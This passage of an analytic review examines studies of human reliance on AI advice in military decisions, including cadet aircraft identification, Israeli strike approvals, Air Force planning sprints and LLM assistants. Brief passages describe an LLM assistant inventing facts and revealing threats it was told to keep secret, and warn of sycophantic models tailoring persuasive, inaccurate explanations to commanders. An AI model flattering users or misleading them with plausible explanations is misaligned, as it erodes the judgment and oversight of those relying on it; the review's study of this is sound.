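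Their case draws on the nine-country experiment, in which Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of, experience with and general familiarity with AI into a single index. As the index rose, the chance of switching after AI advice went from 20% to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% among those with the strongest background. They propose that complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people who know more have learned its limits. West Point cadets would be further along this curve than the public.

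The curve only moderately supports that explanation. It shows how often people changed their minds, and a change could correct a mistake or introduce one. Few people were at the upper end, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions perfectly. Horowitz and Kahn report more direct evidence for people who had done badly in practice. Among those who took the AI's advice and changed their answer, the share who improved it rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

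The cadet study shows little sign of the same effect. Kahn and colleagues found that being at West Point cut the odds of following the AI's wrong advice by about 61%, after controlling for background in AI, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex. None of the other characteristics, including background in AI, had a clear effect. If cadets did better because they knew more about AI, one would expect people with more knowledge of it to do better in general. However, the analysis tested for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the nine-country study.

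Cadets followed the AI's advice about half as often as the public, although the two groups had almost the same average score on a scale of trust in AI (0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public). People's attitudes also didn't predict whether they would follow wrong advice. Attitudes do have some relevance, since people with very little trust in AI switched less in the nine-country study. But a headquarters that gave its officers this questionnaire would learn little about which of them a faulty system could mislead.

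A simpler explanation is that cadets were better at identifying aircraft. The comparison group had no time limit and only two possible answers, yet got just 52% of the practice aircraft right, so many of them were probably guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to defend an answer and little chance of noticing that the AI is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five aircraft give only a rough measure of skill.

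Effort may explain the difference between cadets and the public as much as skill does. The cadets took part at their course director's request, while members of the public answered an online survey. Fewer than half of the invited cadets finished, so those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

The groups differed in other ways too. The public sample came from nine countries and was 43% male, while the cadets were 72% male. The surveys were also three years apart, and Kahn and colleagues accept that wider exposure to AI tools since 2022 accounts for some of the cadets' stronger background. They argue that the comparison is still fair because the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowing about technology. This is true of identifying the aircraft, but people's reactions to advice from "an AI algorithm" could easily have changed between 2022 and 2025.

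To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign some cadets to a course on AI and give every cadet the aircraft task afterwards. Testing cadets on arrival and again at graduation would be easier, but any change could also be due to their being older or having used more AI.

### What the press made of it

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the experiment as good news about chatbots. It described automation bias as trusting "a mistaken chatbot" and said that West Point's teaching efforts "seemed to work". But the cadets received only a one-sentence recommendation from an algorithm supposedly trained to identify aircraft, and unlike a chatbot, it could not take questions. A language model can produce a long defense of a wrong answer, and the earlier experiments on wording suggest that length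 alone can raise confidence.

The headline's claim about training also goes beyond the experiment, which included no training and did not compare cadets who had taken an AI course with those who had not. Kahn and colleagues are partly to blame, because they write early on that they cannot prove the effect of training but conclude that their results suggest education can reduce such biases. Horowitz was more careful in the article, saying that training "could be effective" and that what the cadets receive is probably not representative of the military.

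Defense One also wrote that cadets were more likely to consult the tool's own confidence indicators, but the cadets had no such indicators, only the statement about testing.

The article also makes a smaller error when it says that about twice as many cadets as members of the public worried about the dangers of AI. The paper's figures, 36.2% for cadets and 16.2% for the public, are the percentage who agreed that AI is dangerous minus the percentage who disagreed. The figures would be almost the same if 60% of cadets agreed and 24% disagreed, while 50% of the public agreed and 34% disagreed, but the proportion of cadets who worried would then be far less than twice that of the public.

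### Whether military use of AI will cause more accidents

Kahn and colleagues present their results as evidence against the fear that AI advice will necessarily increase military accidents and miscalculation. The word "necessarily" makes this a modest claim, and the cadets' results give it some support. The cadets received very poor advice but seem to have finished about as accurate as they started.

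But a lower error rate per decision doesn't guarantee fewer accidents. If an AI system made 1,000 identifications and got 50 wrong, then at the rates in the experiment it would lead cadets to abandon about four right answers and the public about nine. If the system were fast enough for cadets to handle 3,000 identifications, they would abandon about 12. Speed is one of the main reasons armies want such systems. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that American forces used AI in the war against Iran to get targeting information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

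A better system might also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets saw ten aircraft and never learned during those rounds whether the advice was right, so they had no chance to get used to a reliable adviser. An officer who has accepted 200 good recommendations in a row may look less closely at the next one.

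The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which people miss a danger because the system didn't warn them. If a language model leaves an enemy brigade out of its summary, the staff has no recommendation to reject. The experiment didn't test orders from above either. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures that require people to trust an algorithm more than it deserves could lead to accidents, however careful the individual operator is.

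The cadets' age and the setting also limit how far the result applies to commanders. The cadets averaged 22 years old, had not yet commanded anyone as officers and risked nothing by being wrong. The seven-second time limit created some pressure, but it cannot reproduce exhaustion or fear. Commanders have more experience, but they also depend on staff who may have accepted the machine's answer before passing it on. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants, officers from other services and officers later in their careers.

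The harder rounds were closest to a commander's problem because a hidden feature could make the advice impossible to verify. A staff with a four-page assessment and time to check a dozen claims similarly cannot verify most of what it reads. In the nine-country study, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones. Kahn and colleagues reasonably left the harder rounds out of their test of automation bias, since participants could not have caught some of the errors. The cadets' low error rate therefore comes only from rounds in which they could have checked everything.

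## Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

The West Point cadets had to decide whether an aircraft was hostile, while Israeli military personnel in another study had to decide whether to approve strikes that might kill civilians. The Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from a machine. Yet in a simulated drone war, people recruited at a university and online usually deferred to a robot that contradicted them at random, even about whether to kill. Neither the Israeli study nor the drone study was designed to test a language model.

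### What the soldiers decided

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In both, researchers tested a replica of the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system currently used for military targeting.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what is almost certainly the same study, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants decided whether to approve strikes, some with information from human intelligence officers and others with information from the decision-support system. The three researchers' project page at the University of Haifa, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the same comparison. The scenarios also differed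 in how much collateral damage, or harm to civilians and their property, a strike would cause.

The researchers inferred reliance from how often soldiers approved strikes. Soldiers were less likely to approve a strike when the system supplied the intelligence than when human officers did, especially when expected collateral damage was high. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. The abstract and Shereshevsky's summary give the direction of the effects but not their size. As a hypothetical example, if soldiers approved 70% of strikes when officers supplied the intelligence and 55% of the same strikes when the system did, the difference of 15 percentage points would measure how much less they relied on the machine.

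Approval of a strike depends on more than trust. According to a reader's comment on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post about the paper, men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Comparing approval of the same strikes from two sources should largely cancel out these differences if participants were randomly assigned to a source.

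### Why aversion may not stop the machine's mistakes

A soldier can trust a machine less than a human officer and still trust it too much. If a system recommends 100 strikes and ten of the targets are wrong, soldiers who approve 70% of its recommendations without telling good from bad will approve about seven of the wrong ones. This is true even if they would have approved 80% from a human officer. To rule out automation bias, the researchers would need to include recommendations that participants could have recognised as wrong, and neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky mentions any.

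The lower approval rate might also reflect reluctance to kill on a machine's recommendation, rather than a general distrust of machines. A system that sometimes advised against a strike would help distinguish these explanations. Soldiers who distrust machines in general should discount that advice too, while those who are only reluctant to kill should readily accept it.

Accounts of targeting in Gaza describe much less caution. Fortune (2024) reported claims by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, which it could not verify, that a system called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 according to how many characteristics of a militant they matched. Its list reportedly included as many as 37,000 people at one point. The officers said they knew the system was only 90% accurate, but spent seconds on each target, mostly confirming that it was a man. Space War, a military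 news site, quotes one officer who spent 20 seconds on each and felt he had "zero added value as a human". It also quotes a military spokesman, who said that an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every target.

Both the experiment and these accounts could be accurate. One officer said superiors were constantly pressing for more targets, and someone under that pressure may approve a recommendation he doubts. Soldiers in a study may also take more care because they know researchers are watching, as another reader of the blog suggested.

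Even real aversion might not reduce the number of strikes. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. At that rate the system would produce 18,250 a year, and officers who rejected half would still approve 9,125. He says armies usually strike far fewer targets than the law allows, partly because they cannot find or attack them all, and he worries that such systems remove this restraint.

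### What explanations changed

Shereshevsky reports that giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap between the machine and the human officers. In the abstract's more cautious wording, explanations reduced algorithm aversion and encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations. According to the reader's comment on Schneier on Security, the second experiment added three points of source data to the strike scenarios.

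If that description is complete, the estimated effect of explanations comes from comparing two experiments, not from randomly assigning people within one, so other differences between the experiments could account for some of it.

The gap could also have closed in more than one way. In the invented example, approvals for the machine might have risen from 55% to 70%, which would mean more strikes, or approvals for human officers might have fallen from 70% to 55%, which would mean fewer.

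A rise in approvals also would not show that soldiers had become better judges of the advice. Two staffs in the earlier example accepted the same share of a model's recommendations, but only one could tell good advice from bad. A total of approved strikes would not reveal that difference. The reported results show that explanations changed how willing soldiers were to accept a machine's recommendations, but do not establish that soldiers accepted the right ones.

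Explanations can lower reliance when they reveal something objectionable. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and used an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. An officer under pressure to produce targets might similarly prefer not to open the panel that explains them.

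### Agreement and trust in medical triage

A pilot study for the US military research agency DARPA examined how explanations affect users who already have an opinion. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) asked 263 civilians with no medical training to prioritise casualties in a simulated triage exercise. Each participant then judged an AI's decisions, some of which matched their own. One group saw explanations by default, another had to press a button to see them, and a third got none.

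When the AI made the same choice as the participant, this agreement raised the odds of a higher trust rating by a factor of 1.87. If half the participants would otherwise have given a rating above some point on the scale, agreement would raise that share to about 65%. Having no explanation was associated with lower trust (odds ratio 0.64) and would lower the share from half to about 39%. The evidence for that effect is weaker, since chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in ten.

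Explanations had the most effect when the participant and the AI already agreed, and the least when they disagreed. Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations reinforce trust rather than create it. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes explanations will correct mistakes, because one side might have learned from the other when they disagreed.

The study measured ratings of trust, not whether people handed over decisions, and it could not show whether the trust was deserved. DARPA's programme deals with dilemmas that have no right answer and on which experts disagree, so a match with the participant's choice does not prove that the AI chose well. The untrained participants also had little basis for judging whether it had, whereas a surgeon might pay more attention to an explanation that contradicted her.

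### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found far more deference. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had been. A robot then gave an opinion, which was random. Participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

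The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot introduced itself as fallible and stressed that the decision was theirs. Nobody told them during the task whether they or the robot had been right.

| | University participants | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
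| Reversed the decision about whether to kill | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the rounds where the robot disagreed with them, the online participants' final answers were right less than half the time. Their first answers were right 65% of the time and the robot disagreed at random, so it was wrong in 65% of those rounds. If they had always switched to its answer, they would have been right in only 35% of them.

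The university participants did show some judgment. Assuming their first answers were as accurate in the rounds with disagreement as in the others, the published figures imply that they abandoned about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. This fits Holbrook and colleagues' finding that people were less likely to reverse a right answer. The same calculation for the online participants gives 70% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones, which contradicts that finding, so some of the published averages may not be directly comparable.

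The online experiment also compared three versions of the robot to test whether human traits increase reliance. People changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid, 68.9% with a talking machine that did not look human, and 65.1% with a machine whose verdicts appeared only in a text box. Human traits therefore added three or four percentage points to an already high rate. At the university, a life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than the same robot on a screen.

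Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive the AI's advice, or giving the advice only on request. These participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, so deliberation would have to involve more than choosing first.

### Why the results differ

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the Israeli study compared a machine with human officers, while Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser. Their participants might have deferred to a person even more often, which would also be aversion to the machine in the Israeli study's sense.

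The tasks also gave people very different grounds for confidence. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had to remember a symbol that had flashed past, and an image-processing machine could plausibly have seen it better. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Those who deferred to it had been about 50% confident in their first answers, compared with 67% for those who did not.

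People who could see the evidence behaved differently. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 Australian trainee officers video clips of someone approaching friendly troops. The person might be carrying a rifle, phone or camera, and the trainees had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels imitating those of object-recognition software, and some labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees were confident in what they saw. With 81 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect, and a label on an object is a weaker prompt than a direct contradiction.

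A strike also involves a moral judgment about how much civilian harm is acceptable, and people seem reluctant to accept that judgment from a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, participants with a robot adviser often questioned its moral understanding, and none reported following it blindly. One said it was "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". This reluctance may explain why the Israeli soldiers' aversion grew with expected collateral damage. Holbrook and colleagues' participants were similarly reluctant to kill, since they were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

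Military experience could also matter, because soldiers know they may have to answer for a strike. Israeli personnel may also have had strong opinions about AI targeting before the study began. The lack of feedback probably made people more likely to follow the robot in Holbrook and colleagues' study, since a running score would have shown that it was guessing. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the West Point cadets also got no feedback on chance-level advice and rarely followed it.

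These explanations remain guesses because the studies differ in too many ways. An experiment could test them by asking the same soldiers both whether a building contains fighters and whether attacking it would be justified. Half the soldiers would get advice from a machine and half from a human officer, and some of the advice would be wrong.

### When the explanation is generated text

If the replica's explanations consisted of source data, a soldier could in principle check them against other records. A language model's explanation is more text from the same model. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026), a paper on museum chatbots, notes that such explanations can be persuasive without being true.

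Suppose a model predicts that an enemy brigade will move south, citing drone sightings of fuel trucks joining its lead battalion. The trucks may be real, but the model may have produced "south" because the commander's question mentioned a southern road. An officer who verified the trucks would confirm the stated reason without learning what produced the answer.

One way to investigate is to remove the drone report and ask again. If the forecast repeatedly changes without it, the report probably mattered. If the forecast stays the same, the stated reason becomes doubtful, although other reports might have been enough to support the forecast. Removing the southern road from the question would test the rival explanation.

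A language model can also tailor its explanations to the reader. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, warn that plausible explanations matched to a user's own criteria can steer decisions even when they are inaccurate. The triage results suggest that a sycophantic model poses a particular danger, because it would raise trust by agreeing with the commander's preferred plan and then supply an explanation in the situation where explanations have the most effect.

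The Israeli results therefore support showing original intelligence reports beside a model's claims more than they support asking the model for a longer justification. They also bear on Perry's case against demanding explanations during a battle, because if explanations change which strikes soldiers approve, leaving them out to save time also affects the decision. A headquarters could compare the options by giving officers sound and unsound recommendations with the original reports, with the model's justification, or with neither, and counting how many sound and unsound ones they approve in each case.

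## Machine-written battle plans at Nellis Air Force Base

The US Air Force has been testing whether a machine's advice is good, whereas the studies of cadets and Israeli soldiers examined whether people accept it. In September 2025, the Air Force gave software and human planners the same simulated problems and had both write courses of action. The best program took less than a minute and 97% of its plans were viable, compared with about 19 minutes and 48% for the humans.

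### What the experiment compared

The event was the third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH 3. The squadron that hosted it is headquartered at Nellis, but Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, places the event in an unclassified office in downtown Las Vegas. Six companies and a team of the squadron's own developers worked with American, Canadian and British operators.

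Some problems were routine, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged. Others were unusual, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled Navy ship, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Each plan had to combine several kinds of forces. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave the example of a bomber that could attack from several directions, each with its own risks and need for tankers, surveillance, cyber support and attacks on air defences.

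According to an article in War on the Rocks, "viable and tactically valid" essentially means that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the available mix of forces. This is a fairly low standard, since a plan that meets it may still be worse than another or fail once the enemy reacts.

The Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports who the judges were, whether they knew which plans came from software, or how many problems and plans they scored. The number of plans matters because 97% could mean 29 out of 30 or 5,820 out of 6,000.

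The Air Force did not name the six companies, and it is also unclear which of their tools used language models. Ohlund warned that language models may not know military jargon, which suggests that at least some of the tools used them. But the program that scored 97% could have been conventional planning software, so its score is weak evidence about language models.

The main comparison is between the best program and typical human performance. Breaking Defense reports only that at least one program made fewer errors than the humans. Without the other programs' scores, it is unclear whether the average program also did better.

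The gap may also matter less to some commanders than to others. Suppose a human crew offers three plans for a problem and each has a 48% chance of being viable. If the chances are independent, at least one plan will be viable 86% of the time (1 − 0.52³). A commander who can recognise a viable plan will then usually have one to choose, while one who picks at random will get an unviable plan about half the time. In practice, a hard problem would probably make all three plans unviable, so 86% is optimistic.

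### Why the software had an advantage

Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The planners had an hour to solve problems outside their normal training, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The planners also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.

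Humans and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of it, but the best programs did not. The company behind the 97% figure had prepared the material especially well by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the narrative documents into a form its software could use. The reported time of one minute presumably excludes that work, which someone would have to repeat whenever the intelligence arrived in a new format.

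The trial lasted two weeks, and Ohlund said none of the six tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps to an executable plan in the Air Force's Transformational Model, which divides command decisions into smaller functions. If software did each step with 97% reliability, the errors were independent and nobody corrected them, about 67% of plans would be free of errors (0.97¹³). The real figure could be higher or lower, since people would catch some mistakes and some steps are harder than others.

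Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations during the experiment. How encouraging that is depends on how many outputs the organisers checked and how closely. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions" that still needed work. This is consistent with the 97% figure, because a plan can be feasible and still need an experienced planner to finish it.

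### Earlier plans that were fast but unworkable

DASH 3 followed two sprints on narrower tasks, and in May 2026 the Air Force combined all three tasks in an event called MASH.

| Event | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Identify possible actions against or in support of a unit or other entity | Decisions seven times faster with software | Software errors "on par" with human errors |
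| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose weapons for a target | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for humans | Accuracy "on par" with humans, but some plans not viable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best program, 48% for humans |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one, according to one officer | Analysis still under way when reported |

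The second sprint gave the clearest example of software quickly producing plans that might not work. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said the software generated ten options to the humans' three, but its options "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, when its sensor might not find the target. He blamed the short sprint, which left too little time to build in checks.

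Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more positive. It reported that accuracy matched human performance and that one change to an algorithm would have raised a tool's validity from 70% to more than 90%. Two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem, so at 70% validity about 90 solutions per problem would be unworkable.

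The software ranked its options, so a commander would not have to read all 300. But the 70% validity rate is for the whole list, and the rate among the top three could be very different. Those three could all be sound, or the ranking could favour plans that look efficient because they do not account for the clouds.

The reported speeds also differ. By Claude's figures, the software was 120 times faster, whereas Ohlund put it at 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The two men may have been describing different runs or counting different parts of the process.

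The rise from 70% in July to 97% in September is weak evidence of rapid improvement, because the tasks were different and the two scores may belong to different companies. The organisers never fully integrated weather into the simulation. In DASH 3, people manually announced weather effects such as closed airfields and delays. The September experiment may therefore have barely tested for the type of mistake that Claude described in the summer.

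The first sprint had a different weakness, which is that some of the improvement could have come from practice. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that battle managers produced three times as many valid solutions with the software, but they had already worked on similar problems without it. The Air Force could have checked for a practice effect by having half the crews use the software first.

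### What the operators said about trust

Nguyen was sceptical before DASH 3 because building these plans is difficult and nuanced. Afterwards she said the software saved time and gave her a good starting point, and that its 80% solutions had increased her trust. Henley writes that the operators' trust rose steadily, but gives no ratings from before or after.

Nguyen described limited trust in the plans, since she expected to improve them before using them. This is sensible if she can find the faulty part of each plan, but her comments don't show whether she can.

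Operators at the other events also spoke well of the tools. During DASH 2 the software often gave reasons for its rankings, and DefenseScoop reports that this made battle managers more confident. At MASH, Captain Adam Sochia said the software gave his team "accurate options" for five or six tasks in the time one had previously taken. But the Air Force's press office chose many of the published quotations, and the operators may well have thought better of the software because they had spent two weeks helping developers improve it.

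Air Force researchers have collected more systematic data on workload and teamwork. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that they did so again in a later sprint, in which a Space Force officer led the crew. Workload data could reveal whether the tools make the job easier, but that could happen either because a tool handles tedious calculations well or because people are tempted to stop checking them.

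### A language model that did not help

In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (2025), Price, Coutino and colleagues tested a tool that definitely used language models. The researchers came from the simulation company CAE and from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Their participants were ten CAE employees with no military experience.

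Each participant guarded a simulated waterside site with a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. Quiet sessions had five threats, one after another, and busy sessions had 14 that could overlap. Everyone did both kinds of session with and without the assistant, in varying order.

The assistant combined three OpenAI models, all now old. Before the session, o1 spent about two minutes writing an overall plan. Whenever the situation changed, o1-mini turned that plan into a suggested next step, usually within ten seconds. GPT-4o answered questions.

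| | Quiet, alone | Quiet, with assistant | Busy, alone | Busy, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Seconds spent looking at the simulation | 363 | 269 | 386 | 312 |
| Workload rating | 39 | 51 | 66 | 71 |

The researchers found most of the assistant's suggestions credible, but participants did no better with it. In busy sessions they investigated about nine of the 14 threats with the assistant and about 12 without it, a statistically significant drop. The differences in threats resolved and in overall workload were not significant. Price and colleagues conclude that performance was comparable across conditions, which plays down the drop in investigations.

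Eye-tracking suggests this happened because participants spent about a fifth of their time reading the assistant's dense text, which left less time for watching the site. They seldom asked it anything but yes-or-no questions. The task may also have been too simple for advice to be worth reading, since sending a suitable unit resolved most threats. Experienced officers with a better display and a harder problem might have gained more.

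Average trust in the assistant fell from 70 out of 100 in quiet sessions to 52.5 in busy ones. This drop is a concern for a tool meant to help people under pressure, although the participants had no other system to compare it with.

The assistant also hallucinated. It placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there was water. When a participant asked whether more armed units could help, it said yes, although it had been told there was only one. It revealed future threats because the researchers had given it the scenario files and its instructions to keep the threats secret did not always work.

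These mistakes could have shown how people respond to bad advice, but they arose by accident. Price and colleagues found them in the logs and did not report how often participants believed them. A participant who ignored the false entrance may have noticed the water or may have been watching the drone.

### Comparing models with officers

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026) compared three language models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1) with officers ranging from new graduates to senior commanders. The models and officers answered the same questions about ten battle scenarios. They had to assess both sides' forces, predict the effects of decisions and explain what would decide the battle.

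The researchers removed names, dates and places to keep the models from relying on memorized answers. Americans became "Side A" and a Sherman became a "Medium Tank". When asked to identify the battles, the models got all ten wrong.

The researchers then scored each response against a list of facts. If the list has ten facts and six of a model's eight claims match, its precision is 75% (six of eight), its recall is 60% (six of ten), and its F1 score, which combines the two, is about 67%. Experts also rated the reasoning as strong, moderate or weak.

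Doumanas and colleagues conclude that language models could give planners valuable support but that AI-led command would be premature. They present the differences in scores as descriptive and did no significance tests. They also ran each model five times on each scenario and analysed only the fifth response, which they considered the most complete and coherent. Choosing a model's best response gives it an advantage unless the officers can also submit their best of five.

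The scenarios came from a wargaming company's website, and some of the "historical" battles never happened, such as a 1977 war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in northern Germany. That war has no historical result, so the answer key must rest on the scenario's design or on someone's judgment. A model's failure to name the battle isn't reassuring either. The test can still compare how well models and officers analyse an invented war, but it can't show that either would have predicted a real one.

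### Good plans and good judgment

All three projects include some measure of the quality of plans or analysis. Price and colleagues also measured how people performed with the assistant, but none of the projects measured how often people accepted or caught a bad plan.

That question remains even when the plans improve, and better plans can make checking harder to justify. Taking the DASH 3 figures at face value, a staff that rejects a machine's plan and writes its own has a 48% chance of producing a viable one, so rejecting the plan helps only if it has more than a 52% chance of being bad. That threshold was 30% in the earlier example of 100 recommendations. If 97 of 100 machine plans are viable, a staff that rejects all three bad ones but also three good ones will end up, on average, with slightly fewer viable plans than if it had accepted all 100.

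This calculation gives every failure the same weight. If one of the three bad plans would send a squadron past an air-defence battery that the software missed, catching that plan may be worth rejecting a dozen good ones. An officer also loses less time by questioning a plan if they can repair it in two minutes instead of starting again.

MASH came closest to testing people's ability to spot errors. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that airmen and Space Force personnel acted as "expert evaluators" who looked for weaknesses in the software's logic. But nobody had planted the errors, so a list of those they found would not show how many they missed. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund described early results in terms of faster decisions and more viable options.

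### A trial with planted errors

A better trial would begin with 20 machine-written plans that experts had checked and judged sound. The researchers would then copy each plan and add one serious mistake to the copy.

| Planted error | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| An infrared-guided weapon for a target under cloud | The weather report |
| A tanker that arrives after the fighters run out of fuel | The timetable and fuel figures |
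| An armed unit that the force does not have | The list of available units |
| A flight path that ignores an air-defence battery | The intelligence map |
| A column of decoys treated as an enemy brigade | Conflicting sensor reports |

War on the Rocks points out that an enemy could mislead a headquarters by corrupting its data without touching the software, which is why the decoys matter. An officer who checked only whether the plan followed from the data would miss the corruption.

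A separate group of officers should first look for the errors with plenty of time, and the researchers should drop any that this group can't find.

Sixty officers could then review 20 plans each against a deadline, with the original reports available. Only two of each officer's plans would contain errors, because officers who found errors in half the plans would soon become suspicious of everything. Different officers would get different flawed plans. They should know that the software makes mistakes, but not how often. One flawed plan should come early and the other late, with their order varied between officers, to test whether a run of good plans makes people less careful.

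Each officer would approve, correct or reject every plan and give a reason. Rejecting the cloudy-weather plan for using too many aircraft would not count as catching the error. The researchers would also have to report how many sound plans the officers rejected.

With 120 reviews of flawed plans, a detection rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, or somewhat more because each officer contributes two reviews. With ten officers, the number in the study by Price and colleagues, the margin would be more than 20 points.

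The trial could also test a remedy by having half the officers sketch their own plan before seeing the machine's, with both groups given the same total time. War on the Rocks argues that reviewing a polished plan is a different mental task from building one. With 30 officers in each group, the trial would detect only a large effect, because the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 points.

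The researchers could connect the results to interfacial trust by asking the officers, a few weeks before the trial and again after the last plan, how much they trust the software. They should not ask in between, since Humr and Canan found that asking people to judge advice can change their willingness to delegate. If the officers whose trust rose most also missed the most errors, the growing trust that Henley describes would be a cause for concern.

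## Testing language models on tactical, intelligence and air-operations questions

Three recent studies tested language models on military questions, but none observed commanders making decisions. In the first, German soldiers analysed a poison-gas attack in Syria, and only this study compared people who had the model's help with people who did not. In the second, people rated a model's answers about encounters at sea. The third tested an offline system on a Brazilian Air Force manual.

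### Answers that read well

Project Comprehension is a method for finding answers that sound good but don't show what they are based on. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts about three situations at sea. The model had to decide whether an approaching object counted as a ship under standard procedures, whether to engage or withdraw on meeting a friendly vessel, and whether to fight or retreat on meeting an enemy one. Some prompts were more ambiguous or less complete than others. Three to five people rated each of 240 answers from 1 to 5 on six labels.

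| Label | What the raters judged | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | How clearly the answer communicates doubts and limits | 0.04 |
| Perceived plausibility | How believable and coherent it is | 0.22 |
| Comprehension support | How well it explains reasoning and context | 0.10 |
| Grounding transparency | How clearly it indicates sources and assumptions | 0.13 |
| Actionability | How well a decision-maker could act on it | 0.23 |
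| Follow-up worthiness | How far it invites further questions | 0.19 |

The answers averaged 2.2 for communicating uncertainty and 2.4 for grounding transparency, compared with 3.4 to 4.2 for the other labels. The raters thus found them plausible and easy to act on, but vague about uncertainty and sources.

But the raters seldom agreed. The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions, and the highest value for any label here was 0.23. Perceived uncertainty had the lowest alpha but scored 0.60 on a second measure, based on pairs of raters who had at least five answers in common, so the amount of disagreement is unclear.

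Nias and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real ambiguity in the answers, but vague labels or careless rating could also have caused it. They had some raters score the same answers twice, which could help separate these explanations. A rater who gives the same score both times but disagrees with other raters probably reads the answer differently from them, while one who changes the score may be guessing. Nias and colleagues don't report how the repeated scores compared.

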